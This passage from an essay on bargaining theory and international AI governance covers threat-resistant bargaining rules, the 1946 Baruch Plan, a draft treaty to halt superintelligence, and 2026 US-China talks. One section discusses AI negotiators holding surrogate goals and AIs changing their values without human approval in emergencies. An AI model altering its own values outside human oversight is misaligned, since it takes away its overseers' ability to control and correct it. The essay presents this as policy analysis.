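where both payoffs depend on the action A has chosen. E_B is the same with the roles reversed. The ROSE value gives A

s/2 + (E_A − E_B)/2

and gives B the rest. This has the same form as the coco value, but a party now improves its position by increasing what it can extract, which is not the same as getting ahead.

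Suppose A acquires a button that destroys $1,000 of B's wealth whatever B does. Pressing it lowers both the best joint payoff and B's best selfish payoff by $1,000. The difference between them stays the same, so A gains nothing from the button. The general theorem is that giving every party such buttons, of any strength, leaves everyone's ROSE value unchanged.

Most real threats are conditional. Project A, for example, would cut off rival project B's chips only if B refused A's terms. Such a threat can make B's selfish responses worse for B without changing the cooperative one, so A can extract more. The inventor of the ROSE value admits that conditional threats still benefit the threatener, but says the benefit depends on what the threatener stands to get, not on how much harm it could do.

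In the linear example, the ROSE solution is halfway between the best deal for A that B would accept and the best deal for B that A would accept. Without threats, those deals give A 0.9 and 0.6, so the halfway point is 0.75, as before. If A threatens to harm B by 0.2, B would accept a deal that gave A everything, and A would accept as little as 0.55. The halfway point is then 0.775, compared with 0.825 under Nash's rule. Doubling the harm at the same cost to A would raise A's share to 0.925 under Nash's rule but leave it at 0.775 under the ROSE solution.

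B's threat of sabotage still has its full effect. The two extreme deals would give A 0.95 and 0.2, so A would get 0.575, as before. If each state could make failure worth nothing or less to the other, they would split influence evenly, which is also the random dictator point when each state is equally likely to be the dictator.

When the parties' utilities are not linear, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions, and the parties may disagree about which to use. There is also no fully satisfying proof that ROSE is the only reasonable rule that resists unconditional threats.

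### Is withholding chips a threat?

Under Gauthier's distinction between harming someone and failing to help them, a state that only refuses to sell chips to a rival seems to do no harm. The United States would leave China no worse off than if America did not exist. But the November rule also applies to data centres abroad whose owners might want to serve Chinese companies. Stopping others from dealing with a rival looks more like interference than a refusal to help. The United States would presumably reply that many of these chips would not exist without American designs.

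Schelling's distinction depends on what the state would want to do anyway. Suppose withholding chips lowers B's fallback by 0.1 and costs A 0.02 in lost sales. If those are the only effects, A would rather sell after talks failed, so withholding is a threat and gains A 0.04. Now suppose a slower rival is also worth 0.05 to A. A would then withhold the chips with or without a negotiation. The fallbacks would be (0.63, 0), and A would get 0.815 even under a rule that counts only best responses.

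The same export rule can therefore be a threat or an ordinary part of A's fallback, depending on A's motives, which B cannot observe. A would have a strong incentive to say that it was acting for its own security, and the rule harms B equally in either case.

The ROSE value can be stricter than either distinction. Suppose a baker has a loaf that he would otherwise throw away, and it is worth $10 to his only customer. The coco value splits the $10 equally. The ROSE value gives the baker practically nothing, because he loses nothing by handing the loaf over. Holding out for a better price is therefore no more profitable than making threats. However, the baker can't recover the cost of his flour unless he agrees a price before he bakes. A state that had already built its chips would be in the same position if it had no other use for them, but chips are so scarce that it could usually sell them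 elsewhere or use them itself.

Negotiators can sometimes avoid the question by keeping chips out of the talks. In Schelling's example, two sides are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one threatens a punitive tariff on something else. The threat has no effect if the other side's representatives have authority to discuss only cheese and cars. China might benefit similarly from a narrow agenda for AI talks. But it would also prevent compensation, and access to chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for a smaller share of control.

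### Keeping the bargain and removing the damage

Unlike the remedies discussed so far, *safe Pareto improvements* are meant to leave who gets what unchanged. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, defines them as changes to how parties bargain that make everyone better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties make the same demands as before, but arrange for failed negotiations to do less damage.

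One version is simulated conflict, in which the parties agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the linear example, if both states threaten and the talks fail, they end up with (0.15, −0.15). Suppose they agree beforehand that referees will estimate what the attacks would have done. If the talks then fail, nobody attacks, A builds alone, and A gives B enough to keep A's lead at the 0.3 it would have been after the fighting. They end up with (0.5, 0.2), which is 0.35 better for each. If the talks succeed, A's share is still 0.65.

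Another version gives an AI negotiator a *surrogate goal*. Its designer makes it care slightly more about something new than about what the designer values. Anyone who wants to threaten the AI will then target the new thing. The AI concedes as much as it would have before, but if the threat is carried out, what the designer values isn't harmed. A government can't easily give itself a surrogate goal, but it might give one to an AI that negotiates for it. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists diplomacy between national AI projects as one case where AI systems might bargain through binding commitments.

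The states can benefit from this approach without agreeing on a fair division. For the same reason, it does not address the objection that the division rewards power.

Agreeing to simulate the conflict also tempts each state to risk asking for more, because a breakdown would then leave it only 0.15 worse off than a deal, instead of 0.5. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to join only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands. One test is whether a party asks for the same share as it would have if the other had refused to take part. This is hard to verify because it depends on what the party would have done in a situation that never happened.

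The parties could also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would create a new bargaining problem. Simulated war poses a further difficulty for states because much of their ability to sabotage each other depends on secret weaknesses in the other side's computers, and revealing those to a referee would let the other side repair them. A state that lost the simulation would also still have its real weapons.

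The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that someone will rule out these arrangements by accident. As a precaution, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human could respond. An AI might also commit itself to a demand before considering any alternative. If two AIs each commit to demanding 60 per cent before either can check what the other has done, both will be bound to a conflict that neither wanted.

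### When threats are carried out

Schelling described the same danger between people who negotiate by post. Each may sign a final demand before the other's letter arrives, and then neither can back down. One defence against threats is to be unreachable, since a threat can't influence someone who never hears it. The AI systems DiGiovanni describes can do this by choosing not to learn what the other has committed to. But if both sides do so, incompatible commitments become more likely.

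A threat can be worth making even when it makes a breakdown much more likely. Suppose talks between A and B would certainly succeed without threats. If B's sabotage threat would raise B's share from 0.25 to 0.425, B would gain on average as long as the chance of failure stayed below about 47 per cent. The limit for A's threat is about 27 per cent. If B's threat created a 20 per cent chance of failure, B would gain 0.1 on average and A would lose 0.25, for a combined expected loss of 0.15.

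Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) discusses threats in a long-term future where groups with different values might trade control over enormous resources. It argues that trade is fairly promising but that threats could undo its benefits. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob may be worse off than if Alice had never existed.

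On many moral views, terrible things count for more than good things of the same size, so even a few threats that are carried out could be disastrous. Suppose 98 per cent of resources go to good uses and 2 per cent to carrying out threats, and each unit spent on a threat does 40 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. For every 100 units spent, the harm cancels 80 of the 98 units of good, leaving less than a fifth of the value.

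Forethought concedes that it has not studied threats in depth. The size of the danger depends on how often people would carry out their threats, though Forethought's argument does not require many to do so. It adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Forethought doubts that all sides would agree to a law against threats, or that such a law would last. A party that expected to gain from threats would want compensation for giving them up, and how much it wanted would depend on how much harm it could do.

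## The Baruch Plan and a draft superintelligence treaty

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country yet had, on certain terms. In November 2025, researchers drafted an agreement under which the United States and China could jointly stop the development of superintelligence. Under either agreement, a leading state would give up its advantage but could recover some of it through the terms.

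### The American and Soviet terms in 1946

The American offer grew out of an earlier, milder plan. In March 1946, consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the authority would have spread its plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would have far more than the others if the arrangement collapsed. In effect, the consultants wanted to make the disagreement point roughly equal once the treaty was fully in force.

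President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American policy to the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's plan kept the authority but left more of the industry in private hands, and he insisted on swift punishment for violators. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could veto the Council's decisions, but Baruch said in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that there must be no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

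Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a counterproposal five days later. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes both proposals, which differed on almost everything that affected power.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | A survey of the world's uranium and thorium | A treaty against making or using atomic weapons |
| Destroying the bombs | After the control system is working | Within three months |
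| Inspection | The authority manages dangerous plants and inspects the rest | A committee studies the question; later, periodic inspections |
| Punishing violators | International penalties, with no veto | National laws, and a Security Council with the veto |

The order of the steps mattered most. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. The survey would have made it show its cards while the United States was still making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned what they wanted and then stopped. The consultants had put the survey first because no authority could control uranium without knowing where it was, but the survey would still have helped the United States.

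The two-state example shows how a state can lose by going first. Suppose state A's fallback is 0.6 and secrecy raises state B's from 0.1 to 0.2. The linear Nash formula then gives A a share of 0.7. If a survey ends the secrecy and A reopens the talks, A's share rises to 0.75. If A makes a concession at the same time that lowers its own fallback by 0.1, its share stays at 0.7. Stages therefore leave the terms unchanged as long as each one lowers both sides' fallbacks by the same amount.

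The order of steps the Soviet Union proposed was no more balanced. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the bombs were eliminated first, the Soviet Union would be the stronger side. Each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first.

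The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than either side made it seem. Wallace and others noted that if a country broke the treaty, the rest could act against it, or even go to war, however the Security Council voted. The real penalty therefore depended on military power. Abolishing the veto would also have weakened the United States less than the Soviet Union, because most UN members were friendly to the United States. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

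### What each side expected without a deal

In early 1946, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that an atomic arms race was certain without international control. They expected the American lead to shrink and thought the country's concentrated industry made it especially vulnerable to atomic attack. They estimated that another great power would need five to seven years to build a bomb with specialised equipment from abroad, and fifteen to twenty years without it. A leading country with those beliefs has a good reason to settle early, while its position without a deal is still strong.

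Other American officials were more relaxed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, little more than three years after Baruch's speech.

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his files. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he seems not to have feared an arms race much, and thought he could catch up or make up the difference with larger armies. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up the American one.

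As in Forethought's example, a deal becomes impossible when both sides are too confident of doing well without one. In 1946, American officials expected a long monopoly and Stalin expected it to be short, so neither side saw much to gain from the other's terms. The arms race that followed was expensive for everyone, as the world went from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

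Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the Baruch Plan to fail, and misjudging the future was only one of them. The United States and the Soviet Union were already quarrelling over Europe and Iran. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have helped it choose targets for an attack.

### Whether the monopoly bought better terms

The United States got some of what it wanted at a conference in Moscow in December 1945, where the Soviet Union accepted that the commission should work by stages. Wu describes this as a trade in which the Western governments agreed to tie the commission closely to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Six months later, Baruch tried to remove that veto and keep the stages.

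On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based largely on the American proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko still objected to losing the veto. In a letter to Baruch, Truman called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But when most of the voters are friendly to one side, their vote is weak evidence of fairness and no evidence of what the outvoted side will sign. The Security Council never approved the plan. The talks reached an acknowledged deadlock in May 1948, and the UN suspended them in November 1949, after the Soviet test.

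Some American officials had doubted from the start that the bomb would be much use in bargaining. In September 1945, Stimson (1945) concluded in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the United States could not use the bomb as a direct lever to make the Soviet Union more liberal. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had been more hawkish but turned to cooperation that autumn when he found the bomb was not helping him in other negotiations with the Soviets.

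The Soviet Union made a small concession in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Cables described by the Wilson Center suggest that publicity mattered more than fear in this decision. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, had told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving out control. Molotov had also warned publicly that one side's atomic bombs might meet atomic bombs "and perhaps something else" from the other. In August, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko had objected that no country had the right to tell others to accept its plan or have no agreement.

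The United States never turned its monopoly into a threat of the kind Nash modelled, though some Americans wanted it to. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. But the threat would have been hard to believe. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, knew little about where the targets were, and expected the Soviet army to occupy much of Europe if war came. The American public was also tired of war.

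Its nuclear monopoly helped the United States write a favourable plan and refuse the Soviet one, but it did not get its own plan signed. Fairer terms might not have worked either, since historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe think a balanced bargain would have been easier to find if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional power.

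### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the newer proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The draft has to specify who controls the halt, but it leaves the question of who will control superintelligence for later.

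The draft prohibits training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable without using more computation.

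An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues say decision-making power "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement on AI can work without those two countries. They expect the council may later admit other states with significant power or with specific leverage over AI development. They want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

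This openly appeals to bargaining power, but it affects the two leading countries differently from everyone else. The United States gets no larger role than China for being ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the disadvantages of their proposal. As long as the council has only two equal members, neither can outvote the other, so each has the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. The draft also supports each country's own monitoring of the other. The American plan of 1946 would have made the Soviet Union reveal its secrets first, while the draft would make both countries account for their chips.

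Whether the leader would accept equal standing depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. In the linear example, a 10 per cent risk would not make A accept an even split if A values catastrophe at zero. If A values it at −1, its fallback drops from 0.6 to 0.44, and it would accept. The case for a council of equals therefore depends on the leader seeing extinction as far worse than coming second. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

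### Leaving after signing

A signed treaty doesn't remove the disagreement point if the parties can withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares arms and environmental treaties to examine how a limit on training might end. It finds that none of them sets specific conditions for the whole treaty to lapse, and that they mainly cover what happens when one state wants to leave. Treaties such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let a state withdraw if it explains what extraordinary events have made this necessary.

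The paper recommends keeping the limit for a fixed period. During that time, a new organisation would work out how to make further development safe, and states could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances. A simple expiry date would be easier to verify, but companies that expected the limit to end could spend the final months preparing to race.

A good condition for relaxing the limit would be accurate, meaning it would be met only if the danger had fallen. It would also be easy to verify, leave states some freedom to change their minds, and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict, and the paper argues that the right balance depends on how far ahead the leader is. If it is far ahead and cares mainly about safety, the treaty can put more weight on accuracy and less on verification and precedent. But a leader that cares mainly about its lead might have more reason to leave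 the treaty when that lead is large.

The paper recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, once far behind, has acquired enough chips to train an AI at the treaty's limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories that gave notice when building began could stay ahead. The exit clause therefore reflects present power, because the notice period is short enough to protect the signatories' lead over everyone else. A short notice period also creates a risk between the signatories, since a state that had prepared secretly would give its partner little time to respond.

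The right to leave can also lead to renegotiation. Suppose a long halt lets B catch up, so the fallbacks move from (0.6, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.3). If either state can force a new negotiation by threatening to leave, A's share falls from 0.75 to 0.55. A could foresee this and ask for better terms at the start, or leave while it was still ahead. According to the paper, states would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which may not be enough to keep a leader in the treaty when its advantage is shrinking.

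Making withdrawal very difficult would not solve the problem, because a state that changed its mind about the danger might break the treaty. The paper gives this as a reason to preserve some freedom to leave. Even a formal exit can be disputed. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

### What other states would receive

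Scher and colleagues want every country to join, because otherwise development would move to wherever it was still allowed. They estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would catch up with the present frontier in perhaps two years. Other states could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return for joining. States that refused could face economic sanctions, visa bans and chip restrictions, and the coalition could disrupt any project to build superintelligence.

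This gives some outsiders more leverage than they would have in a deal that only divided the benefits of AI, because the United States and China can't maintain a worldwide halt if another country hosts the banned work. Sanctions reduce that leverage. A country that would gain 0.1 from hosting such work will want benefits worth at least that much to join, but if sanctions would reduce its payoff by 0.1, it gains nothing by staying out. A country with no chips and no prospect of getting any has little leverage. It would still benefit from a lower risk of extinction, but it would have no seat on the council that decides when the halt should end.

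In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those were before. They propose three criteria for allocating the benefits and don't defend a single theory of justice. Universal benefit means that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives gets a share, because everyone was exposed to the risk. Magnanimity means satisfying a wide range of people's values, including basic welfare for all, where this would take only a tiny fraction of the available resources. Continuity means preventing wealth and power from becoming far more concentrated than they are now, or changing hands far more drastically than people today would expect.

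In the draft agreement, access to AI infrastructure is an inducement, so a state that would sign anyway may get very little. If states were instead given a universal benefit as compensation for risk, that state would have as good a claim as one that could cause trouble. The compensation could also take only a small share of the total. In Forethought's example, setting aside 1 per cent of the 10,000 units for everyone else would provide ten times what either country has today, and would reduce each country's half only from 5,000 to 4,950.

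These criteria give some weight to present power. Continuity protects those who already have wealth and influence from suddenly losing their positions, although it also limits how far a leader in AI could pull ahead. Bostrom and colleagues try to stay fairly neutral between the private interests of influential actors and treat political feasibility as relevant. They also say that a path on which one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage could be better if that actor could then prevent a global catastrophe.

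But they exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. If superintelligence gave A and B more reason to harm each other, this test would exclude the advice "attack each other more", even though it would describe both sides' incentives. The test also seems to rule out a principle that each side should exploit its threat advantage. It doesn't rule out paying a strong state enough to join, when everyone would be worse off if it stayed out.

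### Where official talks stand

Governments have not come close to either kind of agreement. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on little more than a dialogue and an incident channel. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control. Bessent described an agreement on military AI, but according to Voice of America, it appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

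Earlier that month, Reuters reported that Trump said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. An incident channel would meet that condition much more easily than a halt that would end the American lead. Neither country has yet offered to limit its most capable AI, so their talks reveal little about what the leading country would demand in return.

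Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Many states that would have no seat on a council of two could speak at the G20, but most countries are not members of that either.
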